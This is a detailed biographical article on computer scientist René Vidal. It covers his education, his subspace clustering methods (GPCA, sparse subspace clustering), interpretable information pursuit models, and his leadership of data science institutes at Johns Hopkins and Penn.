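# René Vidal: Career, Research and Institutional Roles

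## Education in Chile and doctoral work at Berkeley

René Vidal is a Chilean engineer and computer scientist who works on machine learning and computer vision, the branch of computing that extracts information from images. He received his doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2003 and taught at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore from 2004 to 2022. He has been a professor at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) since January 1, 2023, the start date announced in *René Vidal Appointed Penn Integrates Knowledge University Professor* (Wojcik, 2023). He holds appointments there in engineering, medicine and the Wharton School and directs a center for data science, according to Vidal Lab's *René Vidal*.

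### Degrees in Chile

Sources disagree about Vidal's first degrees. On the page of his former laboratory, University of Pennsylvania's *René Vidal, PhD*, he lists one degree from the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile, a B.S. in electrical engineering in 1997, which he completed as valedictorian. Johns Hopkins Medicine gives the same account. The faculty page at Penn's medical school, Perelman School of Medicine's *René E Vidal, PhD*, lists three: a B.S. in industrial engineering with electricity in 1995, a master's in engineering with a specialty in automatic control in 1997, and a diploma in industrial engineering with electricity, also in 1997. He received the 1995 B.S. and the diploma summa cum laude.

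The longer record is preferable, partly because it can explain the shorter one. *Electrical Engineering, C.Engr. of Ind* (2018), a program description from his old university, Pontificia Universidad Catolica de Chile, says that students first earn a licentiate and then a professional title, and that programs of this kind take five to six years in all. The course combines industrial and electrical engineering, which may be why some American pages call Vidal's subject industrial engineering and others electrical. If the rules were similar in the 1990s, the B.S. of 1995 is the licentiate, the diploma of 1997 is the professional title, and the short biographies combine the two under the later date. This is an inference, since the description dates from some twenty years after the degrees. Penn Today and the medical school both report that he left Chile with a master's as well as a bachelor's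 degree.

### Berkeley and the pursuit-evasion games

Automatic control, the subject of that master's, is the engineering of systems that measure their own behavior and correct it. It was a natural preparation for Berkeley, where Vidal earned an M.S. in 2000 and a PhD in 2003, both in electrical engineering and computer science. Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Rene Esteban Vidal* names S. Shankar Sastry as his adviser. Sastry earned his own doctorate at Berkeley in 1981, taught at MIT and Harvard, and chaired the Berkeley department from 2001 to 2004. His students worked on flying and driving robots, among other things, and several became Vidal's co-authors, including Omid Shakernia, Jin Kim, Hyunchul Shim and Yi Ma. Academic Tree's *S. Shankar Sastry* lists all four among Sastry's doctoral students of those years.

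Much of the robotics work involved pursuit-evasion games, in which one team of vehicles tries to catch another. In *Hierarchical System for Multiple-agent Scenarios*, Kim, Shim and colleagues used such a game as the case study for their control scheme, before the vehicle experiments took place. In *Pursuit-evasion games with unmanned ground and aerial vehicles*, Vidal, Rashid and colleagues (2001) then implemented an architecture for a mixed team that had to pursue evaders and map the terrain at the same time. Each vehicle had considerable autonomy but could still coordinate with the team.

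Vidal, Shakernia and colleagues gave the fuller account in October 2002, in *Probabilistic pursuit-evasion games*. Some earlier work on pursuit had produced overcautious strategies because it guarded against an evader of unlimited speed. The 2002 paper used probabilities instead and compared two "greedy" policies, which take the move that looks best now without planning the whole chase. As their names suggest, the local-max policy looks for the best move near the pursuer and the global-max policy looks across the whole map. The team ran the games in simulation and with real aerial and ground vehicles. They related the expected time to capture to the evaders' speed and intelligence and to the pursuers' sensing ability.

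A pursuer that relies on a camera also has to deal with video in which every point moves, including the background, because both the pursuer and its quarry are moving. *Vision-Based Detection of Autonomous Vehicles for Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Vidal and Sastry, 2002) gave an algorithm that estimates the position and orientation of several evaders from the images of several moving pursuers. The algorithm does not require advance information about how many evaders there are or which image measurements come from which evader. Motion segmentation means separating the moving objects in a video by how their tracked points move, and the term appears in the title of Vidal's thesis, *Generalized Principal Component Analysis (GPCA): An Algebraic Geometric Approach to Subspace Clustering and Motion Segmentation*.

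### Subspaces and the problem of sorting

A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat set that passes through the origin of a larger space. Clustering means sorting unlabeled data into groups, and subspace clustering does this by assuming that each group lies near its own subspace. In Amazon Science's *René Vidal wins 2021 Edward J. McCluskey Technical Achievement Award*, Vidal gives the example of splitting a collection of untagged photographs of different people into one group per person.

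There are physical reasons to expect photographs and videos to fall on flat sets. A photograph of 1,200 pixels is a list of 1,200 numbers, or a point in a space of 1,200 dimensions. The journal article *Generalized Principal Component Analysis (GPCA)* (Vidal, Ma and Sastry, 2012), first published in 2005, relies on an earlier finding that images of one matte object under all possible lighting lie close to a subspace of only a few dimensions. In video, the track of one point on an object through 30 frames has two image coordinates per frame, so it is a point in a space of 60 dimensions. Under a standard simplified model of the camera, all the tracks from one rigid object lie in a subspace of two, three or four dimensions. A second object that moves differently has a different subspace, so sorting the tracks by subspace also sorts them by object.

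The task is circular. Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method for finding the single subspace that best fits a set of points, can fit a subspace to each group only once the groups are known, but assigning each point to its nearest subspace requires knowing the subspaces. Since neither is known at the start, most methods of the time guessed the subspaces at random and then alternated between assigning points and refitting. A bad first guess could leave them stuck on a wrong answer.

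### How GPCA works

Vidal's way out was to describe all the subspaces at once with a polynomial, so that the question of which point belongs where does not arise until the end. The simplest case is the one in which each subspace is just one dimension smaller than the space around it, such as lines in a plane or planes in ordinary space. Each then has a single perpendicular direction, its normal. Call the normals b₁ to bₙ. A point x lies on the first subspace exactly when the dot product b₁·x is zero, on the second when b₂·x is zero, and so on. Now multiply these expressions together:

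p(x) = (b₁·x)(b₂·x) ⋯ (bₙ·x)

A product is zero as soon as one factor is zero, so p vanishes at every data point, whichever group the point comes from.

The normals are unknown, but multiplying out p gives a sum of terms such as x², xy and y² with unknown coefficients. Substituting a data point into p = 0 gives one linear equation in those coefficients. With enough well-spread points, linear algebra gives the coefficients up to an overall scale, which makes no difference.

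The groups can be recovered from the gradient of p, the vector of its partial derivatives. By the product rule, the gradient is a sum of n terms, each with one factor differentiated and the others unchanged. At a point on the first subspace, b₁·x is zero, so every term that still contains it is zero. The remaining term is a multiple of b₁. The gradient at a data point is therefore normal to the subspace containing that point.

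Two lines in the plane, y = 0 and y = x, illustrate this. The polynomial that vanishes on both is p = y(x − y) = xy − y², and it can be recovered up to scale from just the data points (1,0) and (1,1). Its general form is ax² + bxy + cy². The point (1,0) forces a = 0, and (1,1) forces a + b + c = 0, so c = −b and the polynomial is b(xy − y²). With b = 1, its gradient is (y, x − 2y). At (1,0) the gradient is (0,1), which is perpendicular to y = 0, and at (1,1) it is (1,−1), which is perpendicular to y = x. A new point such as (3,3) has gradient (3,−3), the same direction as (1,−1), so it belongs to the second line. At the origin, where the lines cross, the gradient is (0,0) and gives no direction, so the algorithm avoids points near an intersection when it estimates normals.

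When a subspace is smaller than this, one polynomial no longer determines it, and GPCA fits several. Vidal and colleagues give the example of the line x₁ = x₂ = 0 and the plane x₃ = 0 in three dimensions. Two polynomials, x₁x₃ and x₂x₃, vanish on both. At the point (0,0,1) on the line, their gradients are (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), two independent normals, so the subspace there has dimension 3 − 2 = 1. At (1,1,0) on the plane, both gradients equal (0,0,1), a single normal, so the dimension is 2. The method therefore finds each subspace's dimension as well as its direction, so the user need not supply the dimension.

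The conference paper that introduced the method, *Generalized Principal Component Analysis (GPCA)* (Vidal, Ma and Sastry, 2003), recovered the normals by factoring the polynomial and showed that a closed-form solution exists only for up to four subspaces. The 2005 article recovered them by differentiating the polynomial instead. In simulations with four noisy planes in three-dimensional space, differentiation gave about half the error of factoring and took a little under twice as long.

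### Collaborators

Yi Ma, the second author of both papers, had finished his own doctorate under Sastry in 2000 and was by then at the University of Illinois. Vidal, Ma and Sastry also worked with the computer vision researcher Stefano Soatto. According to a bibliography at Encyclopedia.pub, the four presented *An algebraic geometric approach to the identification of a class of linear hybrid systems* at a control conference in 2003. The paper applied the algebra to a problem in control engineering. A hybrid system switches between several modes of behavior, as a heated room does when the thermostat turns the heat on or off. Measurements from such a system mix the modes together, so an engineer who wants an equation for each mode faces the same circular problem as before and must first work out which measurement came from which mode. The four also wrote a paper on recovering several independent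 motions, including rotations, from two views of a scene.

### Results and limits

The 2005 article's best evidence for GPCA on real video comes from three short sequences that other researchers had already used. Two follow a car from a moving camera, and the third follows a person's moving head. They contain 136, 63 and 73 tracked points over 30, 17 and 100 frames, respectively. GPCA correctly estimated that each sequence had two motions and put every point in the right group. An older algebraic method by Costeira and Kanade had classified 60.3, 71.3 and 58.8 percent of the points correctly. Only a multistage procedure by Kenichi Kanatani matched GPCA on all three, but it needed much more computation. GPCA did equally well on photographs of three people's faces, each under 64 lighting conditions.

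These tests are small, with two motions or three faces each. Vidal and colleagues wrote that algorithms built for a particular task could easily outperform GPCA, which they recommended mainly as a starting point for the iterative methods. Those methods otherwise begin from a random guess, and in the simulations, starting with GPCA reduced their error to roughly 35 to 50 percent of its level with a random start.

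Noise is one reason for the modesty. When the data are imperfect, no useful polynomial vanishes at every point, so GPCA uses the coefficients that come closest in the least-squares sense. This fit lets the coefficients take any values, although only some combinations correspond to a product of linear factors. Ignoring that constraint keeps the equations linear but reduces accuracy more as the number of subspaces grows. The basic algorithm also assumes that the data contain no outliers, points that lie far from every subspace, and the GPCA paper left open how best to make it robust to them.

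The number of coefficients is the other difficulty. For n subspaces in a space of D dimensions, each polynomial has

M = (n + D − 1)! / (n! (D − 1)!)

coefficients, and the method needs at least M − 1 data points to find them. Two lines in a plane require three coefficients, as in the example above. Two motions in 30 frames of video, where D is 60, require 1,830, and the first car sequence had only 136 points to offer. Four motions would require 595,665. Vidal and his co-authors got around this by first projecting the data onto a space with one dimension more than the largest subspace. For motion that means five dimensions, and the count for two motions falls to 15. The projection almost always keeps the subspaces distinct, although with noisy data it is unclear which projection to choose. It is also little help when there are many groups: ten motions in five dimensions still need 1,001 coefficients.

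Vidal's later work at Johns Hopkins on sparse subspace clustering writes each data point as a combination of a few others and does not use the polynomials. The algebraic approach still has one advantage, since on clean data in general position it is certain to find the right groups even when the subspaces are nearly as large as the space that contains them. The sparse method does not apply in that case.

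Vidal, Ma and Sastry returned to the subject in a 566-page textbook, also called *Generalized Principal Component Analysis*, which Springer published in April 2016. Written for graduate students and beginning researchers, the book starts with a single subspace, moves on to several, and then covers applications. It adds statistical, geometric and computational methods to the algebraic approach of the thesis. It also covers data with gross errors and outliers, which the 2005 article had left for future research.

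## Research and collaborators at Johns Hopkins

After his doctorate, Vidal was a research fellow at National ICT Australia, an information technology research institute, from September to December 2003. He joined Johns Hopkins in 2004 as an assistant professor of biomedical engineering. According to his laboratory page, he became an associate professor in 2010 and a full professor in 2015. He later held the Herschel Seder chair in the same department. He also had secondary appointments in computer science, electrical and computer engineering, and mechanical engineering.

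### A vision laboratory in biomedical engineering

As a vision researcher, Vidal fit in biomedical engineering because much medical data consists of images and video. Johns Hopkins Medicine lists biomedical imaging first among his research fields, ahead of computer vision and machine learning, and places his Vision Dynamics and Learning Lab in the university's Center for Imaging Science. Ertan Cetingul's doctoral work there dealt with heart motion and tracing fibers in diffusion scans. Giann Gorospe classified heart muscle cells grown from stem cells, and other members of the group looked for tics in video of people with Tourette syndrome.

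VIDAL Lab lists 22 former doctoral students with Johns Hopkins degrees from across the engineering school, some of whom had a different primary adviser. Ten earned their degrees in electrical and computer engineering, only six in biomedical engineering, four in computer science, and one each in mechanical engineering and applied mathematics.

Surgery was the medical subject closest to Vidal's earlier work on motion. Surgical robots record video of an operation and the movements of their arms, and the group used both to recognize a surgeon's gestures and level of skill. The main collaborators were Luca Zappella, a postdoctoral researcher from 2011 to 2013, and Benjamín Béjar, who came as a master's student and returned as a research scientist from 2017 to 2019. In 2013, Vidal published a study with them and the computer scientist Gregory Hager on classifying gestures by combining video and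 robot motion data. He and Hager also co-advised Colin Lea, who finished a doctorate on fine-grained action recognition in 2017. That year, Vidal co-authored an article presenting a dataset and benchmarks for dividing robotic operations into gestures and recognizing each one.

### Sparse subspace clustering

Sparse subspace clustering (SSC), the best-known method from these years, came out of a doctoral project by Ehsan Elhamifar, Vidal's student from 2006 to 2012. It addresses the same sorting problem as the earlier GPCA. In *Sparse Subspace Clustering*, Elhamifar and Vidal (2012) started from a property they called self-expressiveness, meaning that a point in one of several subspaces can be written as a weighted sum of other points in the dataset. There are usually infinitely many such sums, but a point in a subspace of dimension d needs only about d others from its own subspace, so a sum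 with very few terms is likely to use points from that subspace.

Finding the sum with the fewest terms is computationally intractable in general. SSC therefore minimizes the total size of the weights, a convex problem that standard software can solve and whose solutions tend to have few nonzero entries. For each data point yᵢ, with all the points stored as the columns of a matrix Y, it solves

minimize |cᵢ₁| + |cᵢ₂| + ⋯ + |cᵢₙ| subject to yᵢ = Ycᵢ and cᵢᵢ = 0

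where n is the number of points. The last condition stops a point from representing itself.

The four points (1,0), (2,0), (1,1) and (2,2) lie on two lines through the origin. The point (1,0) is half of (2,0), so a weight of ½ on (2,0) is enough to produce it. If (1,1) were also used, (2,2) would need a weight of the opposite sign to cancel the vertical component. The pair would then add nothing to the sum but would increase the total weight, so the minimum leaves both out. Likewise, (2,0) is twice (1,0), (1,1) is half of (2,2), and (2,2) is twice (1,1).

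The next step turns these weights into a similarity graph, whose nodes are the data points. The strength of the link between two points is the sum of the absolute values of the weights each has on the other. The link between (1,0) and (2,0) has strength ½ + 2 = 2.5, as does the link between (1,1) and (2,2). Every other link has strength zero, so the graph has two separate pieces.

Spectral clustering then finds the groups in the graph. It computes eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the links, and uses their entries as new coordinates for the points. Here the two relevant eigenvectors can be chosen so that each equals 1 on a different piece of the graph and 0 on the other. Both points on the first line then have coordinates (1,0) and both points on the second have (0,1), so any simple clustering method can separate them. Real data seldom gives perfectly separate pieces,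 but spectral clustering can tolerate a few weak links between points in different groups.

The simplest guarantee covers independent subspaces, whose dimensions add up to the dimension of the space they span together. Two distinct lines through the origin of a plane are independent, for example, since 1 + 1 = 2. For noise-free data from independent subspaces, Elhamifar and Vidal proved that the method represents each point using only other points in its group, provided those other points still span the group's subspace.

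If a third line is added in the plane, the lines are no longer independent, and the result depends on the total weight of each sum. Suppose the data also include (1,−1) and (2,−2). The point (2,0) is still twice (1,0), with a total weight of 2, but it is also half of (2,2) plus half of (2,−2), with a total weight of 1. SSC would use the second sum and link (2,0) to the wrong lines. Elhamifar and Vidal recommended first scaling all points to length one, which does not change their groups. After scaling, the correct sum has a total weight of 1 and the wrong one about 1.41, so SSC links the point to the correct line.

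In higher dimensions, scaling alone does not satisfy the 2012 paper's condition for subspaces that meet only at the origin. The points within each subspace must also be well spread, and the angles between subspaces must be large enough. For four-dimensional subspaces and points of length one, the condition can hold only if the smallest angle between any two subspaces exceeds 60 degrees. In the video benchmark that Elhamifar and Vidal used, the smallest angles were always below 10 degrees. The theorem for independent subspaces has neither requirement and may be more relevant for video, although real tracks always contain noise. Neither theorem covers two planes in ordinary space, because they share a line.

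These guarantees rule out links between groups, but the clustering could still be wrong because a single group could split into several pieces. Earlier research had shown that this can happen when points are oddly distributed in subspaces of four or more dimensions. Elhamifar and Vidal did not see such splits in their experiments, but they proposed an extra term that encourages points in a group to use the same few neighbors.

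SSC improved on GPCA in two main ways. It requires less computation, because the number of coefficients in GPCA grows rapidly with the number of groups, while SSC has one weight for each pair of points however many groups there are. It also handles bad data better. When a tracker fails for a few frames, the track contains a few wildly wrong numbers, and SSC can estimate these errors, along with ordinary noise, in the same optimization that finds the weights. Neither method needs the dimensions of the subspaces in advance.

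Elhamifar and Vidal also tested SSC on far more videos than the three short sequences in the GPCA article. They used the Hopkins 155 benchmark, which has 120 videos with two motions and 35 with three. SSC put an average of 2.18 percent of the points in the wrong group, against 2.56 percent for the best competitor, a low-rank method with an added processing step, and 4.10 to 5.41 percent for the others. On the videos with three motions, that competitor did slightly better than SSC, at 4.03 percent against 4.40. Elhamifar and Vidal gave every algorithm the number of motions, because estimates of it from noisy data were often unreliable.

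SSC scaled poorly to large datasets because it solves an optimization problem for every point over all the others. Chong You, a doctoral student from 2012 to 2018, worked on this with Vidal and Daniel Robinson. In *Scalable Sparse Subspace Clustering by Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2015), they replaced the optimization with a greedy search. The search picks the point most closely aligned with the target, subtracts the part of the target that this point explains, and repeats on the remainder. In the four-point example, with the points scaled to length one, (1,0) has an alignment of 1 with the other point on its line and about 0.71 with the points on the diagonal. The search therefore picks the point on the same line and stops, because nothing remains.

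This version ran orders of magnitude faster and handled up to 100,000 points. Chong You and colleagues proved that it keeps the guarantee for independent subspaces. For other arrangements, they gave a condition much like the earlier one, requiring points in different groups to be well separated in angle and points within each group to be well spread. The proofs again assume noise-free data.

### Local and global minima in deep learning

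Benjamin Haeffele, who completed a doctorate in biomedical engineering in 2015 under Vidal and Eric Young, stayed with the laboratory as a research scientist until 2025. His work with Vidal concerned factorization, which approximates data by a product of simpler pieces, such as two matrices U and V. Such problems can have local minima, which are solutions that no small change improves, although a better one may exist elsewhere. In *Global Optimality in Tensor Factorization, Deep Learning, and Beyond*, Haeffele and Vidal (2015) showed that a local minimum is also global if the same slice of every factor is entirely zero. In a matrix factorization, this means that the same column is zero in both U and V, and in a network with one hidden layer, it means that a hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. If adding a new unit could improve the fit, a small change to the zero unit's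 weights could improve it too, so the solution would not be a local minimum.

For example, suppose u and v should multiply to 1, with a penalty on their size, so that the quantity to minimize is ½(1 − uv)² + (λ/2)(u² + v²). If λ is less than 1, increasing u and v together slightly from zero lowers the total, so u = v = 0 is not a local minimum. If λ is 1 or more, it is a local minimum, and no other choice of u and v gives a lower total.

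The theorem requires a suitable error measure and a mapping and penalty that scale in the same way. Rectified linear units, for example, pass positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling all the weights in a network with one hidden layer of these units multiplies its output by four, so the penalty must also grow fourfold. Older sigmoid units do not scale like this, and Haeffele and Vidal suggested that the difference might partly explain why rectified units train better. They also proved that, if the factors are large enough, a path of purely local descent leads from any starting point to a global minimum. For deeper networks, however, the results require many parallel subnetworks, whose number can grow. The standard image networks of the time were single networks of fixed size, so the theory applied to them only in part.

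### Information pursuit

Vidal's later work on interpretable models began from dissatisfaction with explanations added after the fact. One common kind is a map of the pixels that most affected a network's output, but other researchers had found that some of these maps hardly change when the network's parameters do. In *Interpretable by Design*, Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues (2022) built a model whose prediction depends only on answers to questions a person can understand. Aditya Chattopadhyay was a doctoral student from 2018 to 2024. Stewart Slocum had joined the laboratory as an undergraduate and worked there as a research scientist until 2022. Their co-authors were Haeffele, Vidal and Donald Geman, a Johns Hopkins colleague who had introduced information pursuit with Bruno Jedynak in 1996 to track roads in satellite images.

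The user first supplies a set of questions, such as whether a bird has a yellow belly. Ideally, the model would then find the strategy that needs the fewest questions on average, but that problem is intractable. Information pursuit instead chooses one question at a time. If Y is the unknown label, q(X) the answer to question q about input X, and h the answers so far, it picks the question with the largest conditional mutual information:

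I(q(X); Y | h) = H(Y | h) − H(Y | q(X), h)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the formula gives the expected drop in uncertainty about the label. With eight equally likely species, the uncertainty is 3 bits. A question that splits them four and four removes 1 bit, while one that singles out one species removes about 0.54 bits on average, because the answer will usually be no.

The process stops when, for several steps, no remaining question is expected to provide more than a small amount of information. For tasks with a clear correct label, it can stop once one label is probable enough. The prediction depends only on the chain of questions and answers, which serves as its explanation.

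In one example, the photograph showed a great crested flycatcher. Five answers established that the bird had a perching shape, an all-purpose beak and a yellow belly, with no yellow on its throat or upperparts. Four species remained likely. An answer about the breast eliminated two of them, and one about the back eliminated the tropical kingbird. After nine questions, the model's confidence in the correct species was 99 percent.

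On the benchmark of 200 bird species, information pursuit was right 76.73 percent of the time and used an average of 14.7 of the 312 available questions. With all 312 answers, the same model reached 76.80 percent, so stopping early barely reduced its accuracy. An ordinary neural network trained on the same answers did no better, at 76.30 percent. The best unrestricted network reached 82.70 percent. Because the more flexible ordinary network did not close this gap of about six points, the loss came from details in the photographs that the questions left out.

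The first version was slow because it had to learn how all the answers and labels vary together and then draw many random samples before every question. In *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions* (2023), Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues trained one network to choose the next question and another to predict the label from the answers. They proved that the best possible pair would choose the same questions as information pursuit. On images of handwritten digits, the time per question fell from about 47 seconds to 0.11 seconds.

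They also tested the faster version on medical diagnosis. With 20 questions about symptoms and 200 possible diseases, it identified the disease in 68.1 percent of synthetic cases, compared with 55.6 percent for a method based on the older kind of model. On two small datasets with about 500 training cases each, the older approach was slightly better, consistent with the prediction in the 2023 paper for tasks with little data.

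### Extension to language models

After the move to Penn, the group applied information pursuit to large language models. A language model can generate its own questions and process answers in ordinary sentences, but the method depends on the probabilities the model assigns to possible conclusions, which are often too high or too low. Chan, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models*, found that uncertainty estimates based on these probabilities barely changed as answers accumulated, so they were little help in choosing the next question.

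Their remedy was conformal prediction, which replaces a single guess with a set of candidates. They used cases with known labels to set a probability threshold, so that the candidates above it include the right one at a target rate, such as 90 percent. A set of one animal indicates more confidence than a set of fifteen. The method picks the question that should leave the smallest set on average. A theorem from earlier research justifies using set size in place of entropy, since it gives an upper limit on entropy that depends on the average set size.

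The main test was a game of 20 Questions in which one copy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, had to guess which of 20 animals another copy was answering questions about. With free-text answers, the new method was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for ordinary information pursuit, and both used about ten questions. These averages come from only five runs, and the results for ordinary information pursuit varied widely. Much of the new method's success depended on getting fuller answers. With yes-or-no answers, it was right 37 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for a rival method that plans several questions ahead.

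Chan and colleagues also tested the new method on 615 multiple-choice questions from American medical licensing examinations, with one language model as the doctor and another as the patient. It was more accurate than ordinary information pursuit in internal medicine and pediatrics and about equal in neurology, where only 36 cases were available to set the threshold. The task was easier than a real consultation because the researchers made the available questions from facts already in each patient's record, so every question had an answer and the doctor model never had to come up with the right question itself.

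### How good are the questions and answers?

An obvious objection is that the explanation can be no better than the available questions and their answers. The 2022 results support the point about questions. For sorting news headlines by topic, the questions were about whether each of 1,000 words was present. The model used about 199 questions on average, which makes for an explanation few people would read. Its accuracy was 71.21 percent, compared with 86.45 percent for a language model that could use word order. Chattopadhyay and colleagues acknowledged that good question sets are hard to find.

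Later work made the questions easier to obtain. *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit* (2023) proposed learning the question set from data by alternating between training the model and updating the questions. In *Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Multimodal Models for Interpretable Predictions* (2023), the language model GPT-3 wrote the questions and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, answered them. This saves experts a lot of work, but it doesn't address the second half of the objection, because the answers still come from a neural network that nobody can interpret.

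In the bird experiments, a neural network rather than a person answered the questions during testing. Its training labels described species more than individual photographs. If most pictures of a species were annotated as having black wings, the researchers marked every picture of that species as having them. An answer could therefore be wrong about the bird in the picture even if it was right about the species. The guarantee that the explanation is faithful covers only the step from the answers to the predicted label.

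Still, the errors are easier to find than in an ordinary network. Someone who doubts that a bird has a yellow belly can look at the photograph, and the chain shows how much that answer changed the prediction. Checking is harder when reading the evidence takes expertise, as with a medical scan. VIDAL Lab lists a 2025 paper that partly avoids this difficulty by using information pursuit to classify chest radiology reports. The input is a radiologist's text, so a reader can compare each answer with the wording.

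## Directing research institutes at Johns Hopkins and Penn

Vidal became inaugural director of the Mathematical Institute for Data Science (MINDS) at Johns Hopkins in 2017, according to the University of Pennsylvania page for his former laboratory. He ran the institute as well as a laboratory. He has since led or helped to lead several other such bodies, ranging from a research collaboration with a fixed budget to a mainly advisory council.

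### MINDS

MINDS brought together mathematicians, statisticians, computer scientists and engineers to develop general principles for analyzing large, complicated datasets. Penn Today lists computer vision, speech, robotics, astronomy and medicine among the fields involved. Vidal's work on subspaces had shown that problems in such different fields can share the same mathematics.

Johns Hopkins University described the institute in a 2022 advertisement for its next director, *Director, Mathematical Institute for Data Science (MINDS)*. MINDS then had more than 40 tenure-line and research faculty, plus their graduate students, and was one of 25 interdisciplinary centers and institutes in the Whiting School of Engineering. Its members had their primary appointments in that school or in closely related ones. The institute helped develop teaching programs on the foundations of data science and ran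 workshops and summer schools. Sponsors of its members' research included the National Science Foundation (NSF) and several defense and intelligence agencies, among them DARPA and the Office of Naval Research.

Johns Hopkins advertised for a new director of MINDS on August 29, 2022, four months before Vidal's start date at Penn. The university wanted a tenured professor who would stay active in research but put leading the institute first. The director was to keep MINDS as the "disciplinary and intellectual foundation of AI research within the University" at a time of heavy spending on AI and data science more broadly. The director would also look for industry partners and could develop joint work, some of it possibly classified, with the university's Applied Physics Laboratory. The university has since also created a Data Science and AI Institute.

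### The TRIPODS institute

In October 2019, NSF's TRIPODS program (Transdisciplinary Research in Principles of Data Science) began funding another institute at Johns Hopkins, on the theory of deep learning and graphs. According to Grantome, a database of research grants, the award was $1 million and ran until September 2022.

The institute aimed to combine two ways of analyzing data, each with its own limitations. Older methods start from a mathematical model of how the data arose, and they assume fairly clean data collected for a specific task. Deep learning does not use such a model, but it needs huge numbers of labeled examples. Its predictions are also hard to interpret, and small, deliberately chosen changes to the input can make them wrong. In much of science and engineering, labels are expensive and researchers need to know how uncertain a prediction is.

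Part of the research was to deal with feedforward networks, which pass information in one direction from input to output. The team wanted to know what functions these networks can approximate, when training finds good weights and how well the results carry over to new data. Other work concerned statistics on graphs, like those used in sparse subspace clustering. The team also planned to use deep networks and graphs together to learn how one structured dataset maps onto another. It would also hold monthly seminars, an annual symposium and a summer school, and introduce new undergraduate and graduate courses.

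Grantome lists the university but no investigator, so Vidal's part in the award is inferred from its close resemblance to his other projects. The institute drew on much the same professions as MINDS, and the public summary of THEORINET, which Vidal certainly directed, describes its team in almost the same words.

### THEORINET

In August 2020, NSF and the Simons Foundation, a private funder of science and mathematics, awarded a much larger grant of $10 million over five years to THEORINET (Transferable, Hierarchical, Expressive, Optimal, Robust, Interpretable NETworks). The collaboration was one of two teams funded by their joint program on the foundations of deep learning. Johns Hopkins was the lead university and Vidal the director. The Simons Foundation's *NSF-Simons Research Collaborations on the Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning* lists 16 investigators at six universities.

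| University | Principal investigator | Co-investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins | René Vidal (director) | Mauro Maggioni, Joshua Vogelstein, Soledad Villar |
| Pennsylvania | Alejandro Ribeiro | Edgar Dobriban, Robert Ghrist, George Pappas |
| Duke | Guillermo Sapiro | Ingrid Daubechies, Rong Ge |
| California, Berkeley | Yi Ma | S. Shankar Sastry, Jacob Steinhardt |
| Stanford | Emmanuel Candès | – |
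| Ludwig Maximilian, Munich | Gitta Kutyniok | – |

The 2020 announcements list the Technical University of Berlin instead of Munich, probably because Kutyniok, the only investigator in Germany, moved from Berlin to Munich. The Berkeley group reunited Vidal with Sastry, his doctoral adviser, and Ma, his co-author on GPCA.

Vidal explained the reason for the project in Duke Pratt School of Engineering's *Duke Researchers Join National Effort to Demystify Deep Learning* (2020). He said deep networks are so large and complex that people mostly use them as "black-boxes without formal guarantees on their performance." As such systems spread into daily life, it becomes more important to know whether their predictions have the properties people want. The grant's public summary makes the same point and adds that designing a network was still an art that depended largely on trial and error on a dataset.

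The researchers divided the work into four parts:

- **Analysis** concerned the properties of a given network, such as what it can represent, how confident its predictions are, and whether they are fair, robust and interpretable.
- **Learning** concerned training algorithms that are certain to settle on a good solution and to work on new data. Haeffele and Vidal's earlier theorem on local and global minima is a result of this kind.
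- **Design** used algebra, geometry and graph theory to build the structure of a problem into the network. A network that predicts the properties of a molecule, for example, should give the same answer whatever order its atoms are listed in.
- **Transferability** concerned ways of representing data that a network can learn on one task and reuse on others.

The other winning team, led by Peter Bartlett at Berkeley, organized its research around three hypotheses about why deep learning works. The first was that a network is easier to train when it has far more parameters than seem necessary. The second was that a network can fit its training data exactly and still predict well, because training favors certain solutions. The third was that depth helps by letting a network build complicated functions from simpler ones. THEORINET's summary contains no comparable set of hypotheses. Its program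 was broader and put more weight on designing new networks with guarantees, which makes it harder to say what result would have counted against it.

Each university had its own focus and share of the grant, with Duke expecting $2 million over the five years. Lerner (2020) reports in *Penn Researchers Join NSF-Simons Foundation Collaboration on the ‘Foundations of Deep Learning’* that the Penn group concentrated on AI in physical systems. Ribeiro, who led the group, argued that failures in medicine, transport or manufacturing are too serious for engineers to rely on systems without a theoretical foundation. The grant also paid for training, including summer schools and an undergraduate research program.

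It is unclear whether THEORINET still operates. Its original five years ended in 2025. A Vidal Lab page that includes news from 2025 still describes Vidal as THEORINET's director, but web biographies are often out of date. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a book by Yi Ma and colleagues, credits THEORINET among the grants that supported Ma's team at Berkeley. This is good evidence that the grant produced research, but not that it was still running in 2026, because the book covers work going back to 2018. Universities often get extra time to finish a federal grant without more money, so Vidal could still be director even if the funders never renewed the project.

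### The move to Penn

By the time Vidal moved to Penn, he had been working with four of its professors on THEORINET for more than two years. His first appointments there were in radiology, at the medical school, and in electrical and systems engineering, a department that one of the four, Pappas, had chaired.

Vidal joined Penn in January 2023 as a Penn Integrates Knowledge (PIK) University Professor. The PIK program recruits faculty whose research and teaching cross disciplines, and appoints each of them in at least two of Penn's schools. His chair, the Rachleff University Professorship, is a gift from Debra and Andrew Rachleff, according to Wojcik. Andrew Rachleff graduated from Penn in 1980 and co-founded the investment firm Wealthfront. When Vidal was appointed, Rachleff was also a university trustee and an adviser to the engineering school.

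Vidal has since added appointments in computer and information science and in the statistics and data science department of the Wharton School, Penn's business school.

### IDEAS

Vidal became the inaugural director of Innovation in Data Engineering and Science (IDEAS), a data science project that Penn's engineering school had started before he arrived, while Amy Gutmann was still the university's president. In Penn Engineering's *Investing in Penn’s Data Science Ecosystem*, Gutmann called it a new investment that would let the university recruit more people and work across disciplines. The cosmologist Bhuvnesh Jain, who later became Vidal's closest partner in this work, hoped it would connect fields as far apart as criminology and astronomy.

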